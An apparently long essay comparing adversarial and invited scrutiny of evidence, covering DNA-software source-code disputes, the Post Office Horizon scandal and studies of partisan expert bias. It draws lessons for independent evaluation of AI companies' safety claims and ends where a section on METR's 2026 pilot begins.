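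In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision. It reasoned that TrueAllele's software could be faulty even if the science behind it was sound, so a judge had to know whether the code did what Perlin said. Prosecutors had cited 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of these and had advised on the seventh, and none of the studies had examined the code.

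Eighteen courts had already refused to let defendants review TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called this line of authority a "house of cards", because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that cited two studies by Perlin without mentioning his role in them. Perlin had estimated that reading the code would take more than eight years, and the judges concluded from this that an expert taking handwritten notes under supervision couldn't assess it without running it.

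Under the ruling, a defendant must first show a particular need for the code, and the trial judge then weighs how specific the request is and how to protect the company. Pickett had shown this need, so the court ordered disclosure of the code along with its testing records, bug reports and change logs. It left the details of the protective order to the trial judge but disapproved of the automatic penalty, pointing to a northern California federal court's model order for patent cases, which lets experts print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty. Anyone who broke Pickett's order would still risk being punished for contempt.

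The judges didn't find any error in TrueAllele. They gave Pickett a chance to look for one.

### The trade-secret argument

Perlin argued that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, that secrecy gave his company an advantage, and that competitors would pay for the code. The court accepted that the code was a trade secret. Disclosure does put such a secret at risk, especially if dozens of defence teams examine the code over the years and one of them is careless.

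Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, answered this argument in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) and later restated her position with several computer scientists in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022). They argue that a protective order gives the owner all the protection it can reasonably expect, so trade-secret law is no reason to withhold relevant information from a defendant. Civil courts already order companies to show their code to the other side, which may well be a competitor. A murder defendant is not a competitor, and Pickett's lawyers had offered to exclude any expert with an interest in a rival product.

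This reply seems right to me about individual trials. It also exposes an inconsistency among some vendors, who, according to Abebe and colleagues, refuse research licences to independent scientists while telling judges that their programs have passed peer review. Secrecy then keeps out both competitors and the people who would normally find the faults.

### Reading the code, running the program and seeing the data

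The *Pickett* court relied partly on errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. A Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025) brief describes STRmix as the predominant program in the United States. In 2015 Australian authorities confirmed that a coding mistake in STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases. Two computer scientists who advised the New Jersey court said that 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios, and that the program had contained at least 13 coding faults.

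The court's account of these errors is confused. Early in the opinion, the judges wrote that analysts discovered the errors after a court forced STRmix to reveal its code. Later they conceded that testing had revealed the errors first. They also wrote that the program had produced "false results" in the 60 cases, but a footnote quotes a news report that the old and new ratios appeared to be the same. Less than two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a list of comments about its software in the case that it considered incorrect.

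These disputes involved three kinds of access, which people often treat as one. A defence expert might read the code, run the program on inputs of their choice, or see the data from earlier validation studies. The Champion (2018), a magazine for defence lawyers, compares reading code to seeing the blueprints of a house instead of just walking through it. Outside testers of AI models also get varying levels of access.

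Adams found FST's hidden function by reading the code. He might have noticed something odd by running the program, but only if he had guessed which samples would trigger it. In a 2008 breathalyser case, New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a source-code review that also found significant errors. But reading code is a poor way to find out how often a program is wrong. Swofford and Champod (2022) also note, in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, that software built by machine learning can be opaque to its own developers even when they have the code.

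Matthews and colleagues had to run the program on known mixtures to find its error rate before anyone could say how much FST's function mattered. They also needed the validation data, which the laboratory had released to defence lawyers in 2012 after a separate court fight. The data came as a printout, so the defence had to scan it and retype part of it.

People who see the validation data can also learn which situations nobody has tested. In a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture methods, the standards institute NIST concluded that there wasn't enough public data for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. Abebe and colleagues cite the review's list of more than 20 factors that affect a program's performance, including the number of contributors and the amount of DNA from each. A low error rate on clean two-person mixtures is therefore little evidence of how well a program handles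 a faint sample from four people.

A federal appeals court has since decided that defendants do not need the code. In March 2026, Judge Bove (2026) upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a gun case where the likelihood ratio was 11.5 trillion. The prosecution had offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele, about 27,000 DNA profiles to run on it, a description of the algorithm and a log of changes to the code. Bove reasoned that the defence could test the program with these materials and had no right to a "fishing expedition" through the code.

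This is a much better offer than Pickett's lawyers received, and it may be more useful than the code for measuring error rates. But a test on 27,000 profiles could easily miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples.

Bove was also too easily satisfied on two points. Cybergenetics had run five other programs on the sample, and he wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. Perlin's own article, Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, gives the five results:

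| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

All five figures pointed to Anderson, but the highest is about 10 billion times the lowest. Perlin calls the two programs that gave the highest figures the most powerful, and some of the variation is surely because simpler programs use less of the data. A jury would still want to know how heavily the figure depends on the choice of program.

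Bove also accepted Perlin's estimate that the chance of an error was about 1 in 146 trillion. Nobody could run enough tests to check such a figure, and it doesn't account for a laboratory swapping two samples. Cellmark's one false match in 44 samples in the 1980s showed why laboratory errors matter.

### Letting the defence choose the test

Abebe and colleagues propose that defendants use this access for what they call robust adversarial testing. They start from the premise that a program can perform very well on average and still be unreliable on samples like the defendant's. The defence makes three choices in this testing.

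It first assembles a pool of test cases with known answers. Ideally the pool would cover every kind of sample, but in practice it would combine data from existing validation studies and public collections.

Next, it picks out groups of test cases that resemble the defendant's sample. If that sample had about 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA from four people, one group might contain all mixtures with 95 to 105 picograms, another all four-person mixtures, and a third the mixtures with both features.

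Finally, the defence chooses a measure of performance and a limit, such as a false inclusion rate below 5 percent. The program passes only if it stays within the limit in every group the defence has chosen. The paper writes this condition as check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*, where *A* is the program and *F* is the chosen family of groups.

In a hypothetical example, a program wrongly includes someone in 20 of 1,000 test mixtures, or 2 percent. If 12 of those errors are among the 60 mixtures most like the defendant's, the error rate for those 60 is 20 percent, and the program fails on them. The 2 percent average would hide that failure.

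A determined defence might be able to make any program fail. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and if each had a 5 percent chance of producing a bad result by luck, we would expect nine or ten bad results even from an acceptable program. The proposal also counts a group as a failure when it has too few test cases for a confident answer. This pushes vendors to collect more data, which is probably good, but it also rewards lawyers for defining groups narrowly.

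Abebe and colleagues recognise much of this. They note that a judge can exclude irrelevant tests, and they accept that they haven't settled what happens when the prosecution objects to the defence's choices. Making the defence commit to its groups and limits before seeing any results would help, but a neutral party would still have to decide whether those choices were fair.

### Who could use the access

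A public defender with no programmer can do little with a right to inspect 170,000 lines of code. Abebe and colleagues write that most defence offices can't afford specialist staff, and courts often refuse to pay for outside experts, as they did in many of the hair and bite-mark cases. Experts also seem scarce, since the same person, Adams, reviewed both FST and STRmix and then asked to see TrueAllele.

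Defendants also need lawyers to win access. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania recorded that Cybergenetics was unwilling to disclose its code but had proposed a protective order with its own terms. The company initially wanted the defence to read the code on an iPad and take notes with pen and paper. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), the defence eventually won a copy that it could run and test. Abebe and colleagues credit this to a coalition of skilled lawyers from across the country, which few defendants could assemble.

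They suggest that scientists write affidavits about known weaknesses and build testing tools that any defence lawyer could use, so that each case doesn't have to start from nothing. They also want governments to pay for technical staff inside public defenders' offices, as the Legal Aid Society has in New York. They support neutral oversight bodies too, but think that people who already work for the accused are more likely to look for the conditions in which a program fails.

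## How the faults in the Post Office's Horizon system came out

Two groups spent years examining Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office. The group that sued the Post Office uncovered far more faults than the group the Post Office had invited in.

### What Horizon did

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu built and operated. Mr Justice Fraser (2019) explains in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that the system recorded each sale, payment and cash delivery, and every four or five weeks calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

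Horizon could show a shortfall that didn't exist. In 2015, it recorded an £8,000 cash transfer four times at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found that the same bug had occurred at least 114 times in five years, at 88 branches.

Subpostmasters who couldn't explain a shortfall could lose their contract, be sued or be prosecuted. Some signed accounts they knew were wrong to keep trading, and later pleaded guilty to false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases itself, acting as alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor.

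### The presumption that the computer was right

British prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its output, a rule Computer Weekly traces to section 69 of a 1984 Act. Parliament repealed the rule with effect from 2000, on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that the Commission had simple breath-testing devices in mind. Horizon, by contrast, handled business for hundreds of outside organisations, from banks to the national lottery.

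Subpostmasters could rebut the presumption in theory, but they lacked the computing and accounting skills to find a fault, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £26,000, had to represent himself in the High Court. He lost in 2007, and the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Seema Misra had a computing expert at her 2010 trial, but her lawyers complained repeatedly that the Post Office hadn't disclosed enough for him to work with. The trial went ahead anyway, and she went to prison while eight weeks pregnant.

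### The investigators the Post Office invited

In 2012, under pressure from MPs and a campaign group led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. The Post Office paid the firm, but the MPs and campaigners helped to agree the terms, and the campaigners' accountant worked alongside it. This made Second Sight more independent than most invited auditors.

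According to Second Sight's *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system*, dated July 2013, Second Sight had 47 complaints to investigate and could ask for the Post Office's file on each, but the papers were scattered across several departments and arrived late. The Post Office had discarded some of them after seven years. In other cases, subpostmasters produced Post Office documents that the Post Office couldn't supply. When Second Sight asked what had happened in a branch, the Post Office sometimes replied by describing what its official procedures should have ensured.

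The interim report covered only four of the 29 reviews that Second Sight had begun. It said Second Sight had "so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems" with the software. It also disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. Second Sight had learned of these bugs from the Post Office. After one of the bugs first appeared, in 2011, the Post Office seems to have asked some branches to repay the wrong amounts.

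Before Second Sight's report was published, Post Office staff worried that Arbuthnot, the MP leading the campaign in Parliament, would want past prosecutions reopened if it disclosed any problem with Horizon, according to a briefing later published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In an email the Inquiry also published, sent the day before the report's date, an employee told colleagues "the good news" that the sentence about systemic problems was still there and that Second Sight had accepted most of the Post Office's suggested changes. Auditors often let a client check a draft, so the changes don't prove improper pressure.

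This report, though cautious, prompted Simon Clarke, a barrister at the firm that handled Post Office prosecutions, to look into where the information about the bugs had come from. He advised that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had testified against Misra, had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. Later that month, the day before a hearing in Truro, the firm told defence solicitors about the report in a letter that the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry later published. The Post Office almost completely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters, but it didn't show Clarke's advice to those already convicted until November 2020.

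Second Sight then investigated complaints for a mediation scheme the Post Office set up in August 2013. The firm asked for complete prosecution files and staff emails, but the Post Office refused to hand over much of this, partly on grounds of legal privilege. Ian Henderson, one of the firm's two directors, complained about the refusal to a parliamentary committee in February 2015. The next month the Post Office gave Second Sight notice.

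In its final report, in April 2015, Second Sight concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view, and that Post Office investigators had often failed to find the cause of a shortfall before prosecuting. The Post Office rejected these findings. That August, after a BBC programme about several convicted subpostmasters, it said there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at their branches.

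### How the litigants got the error log

Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, starting in April 2016. A litigation funder paid for the case in return for a share of any winnings.

The claimants' lawyers asked at the outset for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, a database describing recurring problems with Horizon and how to deal with them. Fraser's judgment records how the Post Office's position changed:

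| Date | The Post Office's position |
|---|---|
| July 2016 | The claimants hadn't identified any defect, so these documents, "if they exist", weren't relevant |
| October 2016 | The log existed but wasn't relevant |
| July 2017 | The log was Fujitsu's, outside the Post Office's control, and nothing in it could affect branch accounts |
| October 2017 | The log was a "complete red herring", about things like printers that needed a kick |
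| After the 2019 trial | The Post Office did have control of the log |

The first of these answers was circular, because the claimants needed the log to identify the defects. American defendants who asked for source code faced much the same problem.

At the October 2017 hearing, the Post Office's barrister suggested a compromise in which both sides' technical experts could inspect the log. The judge, Fraser, therefore didn't have to order it, though the offer would have been much less likely if he hadn't asked pointed questions. Both experts found the log highly relevant.

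The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu turned out to give independent experts on either side of a court case a right of access to such records. Fraser thought similar wording had probably been in the contract since 2006. If so, the Post Office could have obtained the log for Misra's expert.

Even a court couldn't get all the log's entries before the trial ended. Fujitsu had told the Post Office that it hadn't kept earlier versions of the entries, but it had, and about 5,000 more entries emerged months later.

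### Two experts and 29 suspected bugs

Jason Coyne was the claimants' expert and Robert Worden was the Post Office's. Before testifying, they produced four joint statements, about 100 pages in all, setting out where they agreed and disagreed. The scientists in *Castro* had done something similar on their own initiative. The second joint statement contained a table of 29 suspected bugs, which both sides' barristers used throughout the trial.

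Coyne and his team had reviewed about 7,500 log entries and incident records, almost ten times as many as Worden. Worden started from Horizon's design and asked whether its controls would catch errors. He also treated a bug as affecting a branch's accounts only if nobody later corrected the error. Fraser gave the example of a bug that creates a false loss of £999.99, which the Post Office takes weeks to trace and refund. By Worden's definition, that bug would not have affected the accounts. Fraser rejected the definition and preferred Coyne's evidence in all major respects, though he acknowledged that Worden had found some bugs that the Post Office and Fujitsu had missed or not admitted.

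By the end of the trial the Post Office accepted that 21 of the 29 alleged bugs were real, but argued that only nine could have had a lasting effect. Fraser called the 21 roughly a tenfold increase on the two it had acknowledged before the case. That slightly overstates the change, since Second Sight's interim report mentions a third bug that the Post Office said it had disclosed to courts.

The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug. Horizon had produced more than 3 million monthly branch accounts, so if, for illustration, bugs had spoiled only one in 10,000, at least 300 accounts would have been wrong. An accused subpostmaster needed to know what share of unexplained shortfalls bugs had caused. Fraser found a "material risk" up to 2017 that a bug had caused such a shortfall, but couldn't quantify it because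 Fujitsu and the Post Office hadn't kept the necessary records.

The trial also established that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said so, and Fujitsu's own witnesses eventually agreed. Until July 2015, the company's logs of the users with the most system access recorded at most when they logged on and off, not what they did.

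Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that the original Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its successor did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He accepted, however, the experts' view that the version in use since 2017 was relatively robust.

### What the claimants won

The two sides had settled for £57.75 million a few days before the ruling. Legal costs and the funder's share took about £46 million, or 80 percent, leaving about £12 million, an average of roughly £21,000 for each claimant. Some claimants had lost their homes and businesses. The government later set up further compensation, but Hyde (2026) argues in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that victims have faced a slow and adversarial claims process.

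The settlement didn't overturn anyone's conviction. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose its problems. Many other people never appealed. After a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Ministers accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people too. Scotland passed its own law.

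A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The government tracks its response to the inquiry's recommendations on a public dashboard, which it updated in October (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

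### Why the lawsuit found more

Being an adversary was not enough to succeed, since Castleton and Misra both challenged the Post Office and lost. The 555 claimants had a funder, an expert with a large team, and a judge who could order disclosure. They could also build on the work of Second Sight, the invited investigators, and their first list of requests included internal memos about a bug that Second Sight had mentioned.

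The two investigations also had different tasks. Second Sight was trying to explain individual complaints, while Coyne was searching for bugs, so he would have found more of them even with equal access. One transaction came up in both investigations. In October 2012, Horizon reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment at a branch in Lepton after a connection problem. Second Sight concluded that the system had "operated as designed" but had given the subpostmaster poor information. Fraser thought the problem was more serious, because the Post Office's usual records showed the subpostmaster making the reversal himself, and only Fujitsu's full audit data showed that he hadn't. The Post Office didn't routinely consult that data when it disputed a shortfall.

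Coyne's method was mostly careful reading, and Second Sight could probably have found many of the same bugs if it had been given the error log and time to study it. But the Post Office resisted handing over the log for more than a year, even while being sued. It also had the power to dismiss Second Sight but not the claimants.

The lawsuit was much too slow to prevent most of the harm. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters by the time Fraser ruled, and Second Sight's weaker report from six years earlier had probably done more than the lawsuit to stop the prosecutions.

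### The presumption is still there

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in early 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and three other members of the House of Lords proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE argued in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) briefing that AI and deepfakes made the change more important. Under the March version recorded by Parallel Parliament, a court could admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would also have to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

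The discussion that month turned instead to changing the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, one of the amendment's sponsors, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that this approach left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

Restoring the rule that prosecutors must show a computer was working properly might not have prevented many of the subpostmasters' convictions. Fujitsu employees were already signing witness statements that Horizon was working properly, and a court could have accepted those as proof. A right to challenge the evidence would probably have helped more, as long as defendants could also see the error log.

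## Whether experts hired by one side can be trusted

In the Horizon trial, the subpostmasters' expert found far more bugs than the Post Office's expert, who had defined a bug in a way that suited the Post Office. English courts require experts to put their duty to the court above any duty to whoever pays them, but each expert's conclusions still favoured the side that hired him. Economists have found reasons to prefer two partisan experts to one neutral expert, though psychologists have since shown that partisanship affects what experts see.

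### When a decision-maker can rely on interested parties

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; final version 1986) considers people who want to influence a decision and can hide evidence but can't fake it. Suppose a company runs five safety tests and publishes four. A reader who knows about the fifth can assume it went as badly as possible. The company then does better to publish any result except the very worst, so the reader doesn't need an opponent to force disclosure. But this works only if the reader knows the fifth test exists and is willing to assume the worst about it.

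A more trusting reader can still reach the right answer if the interested parties' goals conflict enough that, whatever mistake the reader is about to make, one party would prefer the truth and will produce the evidence for it. That party must have the evidence, though. Lee Castleton badly wanted the court to know about Horizon's faults, but Fujitsu had the error log.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

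Someone also has to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) studied what happens when a decision-maker can't observe how hard an investigator works and can pay the investigator based only on the decision.

In an invented example, a judge can award a claimant a high, medium or low sum. The award should be high if there is evidence only for the claimant, low if there is evidence only for the defendant, and medium if there is evidence for both or neither. Looking for either kind of evidence takes £10 worth of effort and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

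Suppose the judge pays one investigator £50 if the award is high or low, but not if it is medium. Once he has found evidence for the claimant, he can stop and collect the £50. Looking for the defendant's evidence too would cost him £10 and create a 40 percent chance of losing the £50, leaving him £30 worse off on average, so he stops. Paying him for a medium award instead would be worse, because he could earn the money by doing nothing.

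Now suppose the judge hires two advocates and pays each £50 if the award favours their side. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of the time. The average payment to each advocate is therefore £12, slightly more than the £10 cost of searching, so both search. The judge sees all the evidence either can find and pays them £24 in total on average.

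The result depends largely on paying investigators by outcome. A conscientious investigator on a salary might search for evidence for both sides, and so might one who earned a bonus for each piece found. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for information, and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. These models also assume that advocates recognise unhelpful evidence, even if they then hide it.

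### The law students who bought facts

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested some of these ideas in the laboratory well before the economists published theirs. In Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, 104 first-year law students played lawyers in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend during a tavern fight. They had five opportunities to buy facts about whether he had acted in self-defence, and each additional fact cost more.

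The researchers told half the students to win for a client and said their pay would partly depend on the verdict. They told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favourable facts that each student found at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

Partisans didn't search harder in general. They did so when they were losing: if only a quarter of the facts helped their client, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. The students then chose which facts to show the judge. The table gives the share of those facts that favoured one party, here called A:

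| Facts found that favoured A | Shown by two neutral lawyers | Shown by a partisan for A and a neutral lawyer | Shown by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two partisans made the evidence look more balanced than it was, which helped whichever side was behind. This is useful if the early evidence is misleading but, as Lind and colleagues acknowledged, it makes a strong case look weaker if that evidence is accurate. A lone partisan shifted the evidence by roughly ten points in every condition.

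The experiment can't show which procedure is better at finding the truth, because the case had no true answer. Each condition had only eight or ten students, and many never had a real opponent, since the researchers paired them up afterwards. The "inquisitorial" version used two neutral lawyers, though in a pure inquisitorial system the judge investigates. The students could also buy as many facts as they wanted from a cooperative experimenter, while the subpostmasters had to fight to get evidence.

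Thibaut and Walker's other experiments found that people tended to consider adversarial procedure fairer. That is a point in its favour, but people can be satisfied with a procedure that gives wrong answers.

A challenger in an AI safety evaluation would usually start at a disadvantage, because the company publishes its reassuring evidence first. The fact-buying result is weak evidence that a challenger in that position would search harder than a neutral auditor.

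### The experts who thought they had a side

Some US states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if experts consider them dangerous enough. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that in such cases in Texas, the state's experts gave higher risk scores than the defence's experts did. The experts might have adjusted their scores to suit their side, or lawyers might have picked experts who already agreed with them.

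To separate these explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived working forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered 118 of them free training in two risk tests if they would then score some case files for pay. Three weeks later, 108 came back, and each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who said, by random assignment, that he worked for either the prosecution or the defence. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender was a high risk. He also hinted at future work.

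Everyone then scored the same files, up to four each, for $100 a file. The researchers discarded the scores of four people who guessed that something was wrong. According to *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims’ statements* (2023), the final groups had 50 people on the prosecution side and 49 on the defence side.

One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum of 40 points and includes items such as whether a person is glib or superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 and relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous offences.

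| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sides | About 3 points in three of the four cases | Smaller, and statistically significant in only one case |
| Opposing pairs far apart in the expected direction | 29% | 18 to 20% |

Two scores are "far apart" here if they differ by more than two standard errors of measurement, or six points on the PCL-R. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* quotes Boccaccini as saying that ordinary variation would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3 percent of pairs.

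The largest effect had a *d* of 0.85, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.85 times the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time.

The PCL-R probably shifted further because it leaves more to judgment. An expert has more freedom when deciding whether somebody's charm is superficial than when counting convictions. Even when the score is fixed, experts can favour one side in how they present it. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, a survey of 109 experts, found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report reoffending rates over five years, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten.

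Many experts in Murrie's experiment seem to have resisted the pressure. In one case, the two groups' PCL-R scores overlapped almost entirely, ranging from about 12 to 35 for the prosecution and about 17 to 34 for the defence, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). The researchers found nothing about the experts that predicted who would be swayed, though public employees among the participants blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones.

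The experiment had no group who thought they were working for the court, so it can't show whether both sides' judgments shifted or only one side's. But a 15-minute conversation is fairly mild pressure, and an expert in a real case may work with the same lawyers for months.

### Later experiments and real cases

Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter, in which 100 experts on children's testimony reviewed a police interview for one side or the other. The experts favoured their own side when the interview was reasonably good but not when its questions were plainly leading, which is the opposite of what the headline says. Bias may therefore matter most in close cases, where a decision-maker most needs help.

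In Europe, Sauerland and colleagues found the effect in three experiments in which students assessed an allegation of child abuse. A later experiment with the same case file, reported in *The use of alternative scenarios*, did not find it, as Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. In their own study of 159 people with relevant training, the side that had supposedly hired the participants made no significant difference to how credible they found the allegation. It did affect which evidence they considered most important, but that effect was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = .047).

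In real cases the gap can be larger than in Murrie's experiment. In an early study of trials over confining sex offenders, prosecution experts gave an average PCL-R score of about 24, while defence experts gave the same people an average of about 18, according to Palo Alto University. Some of this gap probably reflects who takes which cases. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

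Much of the disagreement between opposing experts, however, is unrelated to which side hired them. *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* measured how closely experts' scores on a psychopathy checklist agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was between .43 and .52 for opposing experts, and .40 for two experts who both worked for the state. State and defence scores were also about equally good at predicting which of 38 confined offenders would later misbehave. A partisan expert's score can therefore still be informative, especially if the reader knows which way it probably leans.

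Experts can have allegiances even when no one has hired them. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) examined three tests for predicting reoffending, including an earlier version of the Static-99R. The correlation between scores and reoffending was .37 in studies by the tests' authors and .28 in studies by independent researchers. An AI company that designs a safety test and then reports how well it works is in much the same position as those authors.

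### Which remedies work

Asking experts to consider the other side more carefully has mostly failed to reduce their bias. Sauerland's participants stayed biased when told to look for evidence both for and against the allegation, and when given three possible explanations to consider. Otzipka and Volbert found no significant effect from a stricter method borrowed from intelligence analysts, in which people compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence against it.

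Courts in several countries make opposing experts meet, write a joint statement and sometimes testify together. Joint testimony, nicknamed "hot-tubbing", began in Australia, according to New Law Journal. The judge chairs a discussion in which the experts can question each other and barristers can question them both. National Law Review cites surveys in which 95 percent of Australian judges were satisfied with the practice.

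Hot-tubbing doesn't seem to make experts less partisan. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and doctoral students assess whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Opposing participants who wrote a joint report and testified together disagreed about as much as those who testified in the usual way. The gap between the sides was very large (*d* = 1.87), but it can't be compared with Murrie's figure because the researchers assigned people to sides according to their existing attitudes. Only 48 people finished the study, so it could easily have missed a moderate reduction in partisanship.

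Joint statements can still narrow a dispute, as they did in *Castro* and the Horizon case. *Adversarial Collaboration* (Snyder, Luecke and Thorson, 2023) describes Colorado's water courts, which require opposing scientific experts to collaborate. These experts build models to predict how a river or aquifer will respond to future events, a task more like forecasting an AI model's behaviour than like matching a bloodstain.

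A neutral expert appointed by the court has no client to please. In Otzipka and Volbert's study, people who thought the court had hired them fell between the two sides in their choice of evidence, but did not differ significantly from either. They also found the case harder than the defence's experts did, which seems appropriate because the researchers had deliberately made it ambiguous. But a neutral expert may have little reason to search hard, and nobody may be able to catch a mistake. In Brandon Mayfield's case, the appointed independent examiner confirmed the FBI's false fingerprint match.

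Hiding the client's identity looks more promising, because the two groups in Murrie's experiment differed in who they believed was paying them. Murrie's institute at the University of Virginia offers evaluations in which the expert doesn't know which side asked, and also accepts joint requests from both sides. ILPPP's *Innovative Referral Strategies* says this suits questions such as whether a defendant is fit to stand trial, but not finding reasons to spare someone from execution, where the request itself reveals the side. Nobody could hide the client from an AI challenger whose job is to attack a safety claim, but it would be easier to hide it from the people who score disputed test results.

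### When only one side has money

All these remedies work less well when one side can't afford to take part. In the example of the three awards, suppose the defendant can't pay for the £10 search. In the 40 percent of cases where a search would have found evidence for him, the judge now awards too much. A judge who knows the defendant couldn't search might lower every award a little, but can't tell which awards were wrong. Lind's lone partisans had a similar advantage, even though the lawyers opposing them were honest and could buy as many facts as they wanted.

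A rich party can also consult several experts and use only the most helpful one. If each has a 30 percent chance of honestly reaching a favourable opinion, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 83 percent. Hiding the client's identity wouldn't prevent this. Making each side disclose every opinion it obtained would help, although lawyers would probably object that this would interfere with confidential preparation.

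Experts who want more work also have to consider who is likely to offer it. In AI, the work often comes from the companies that control access to the models. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but still needs that access.

Someone else could fund the challengers, but how they are paid would still matter. A flat fee gives them little financial reason to keep searching, while a bonus for each alleged flaw would encourage them to exaggerate. Paying only for flaws that are upheld after the company replies avoids some of this, as long as someone other than the company or the challenger makes that decision.

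## How invited evaluators work inside AI companies in 2026

Evaluators invited into AI companies depend on their hosts much as Second Sight depended on the Post Office, which gave it notice a month after one of the firm's directors complained to Parliament about withheld files. Even so, some evaluators saw far more in 2026 than before, and METR publicly contradicted a company that had given it internal data and staff interviews.

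### METR's pilot with four companies

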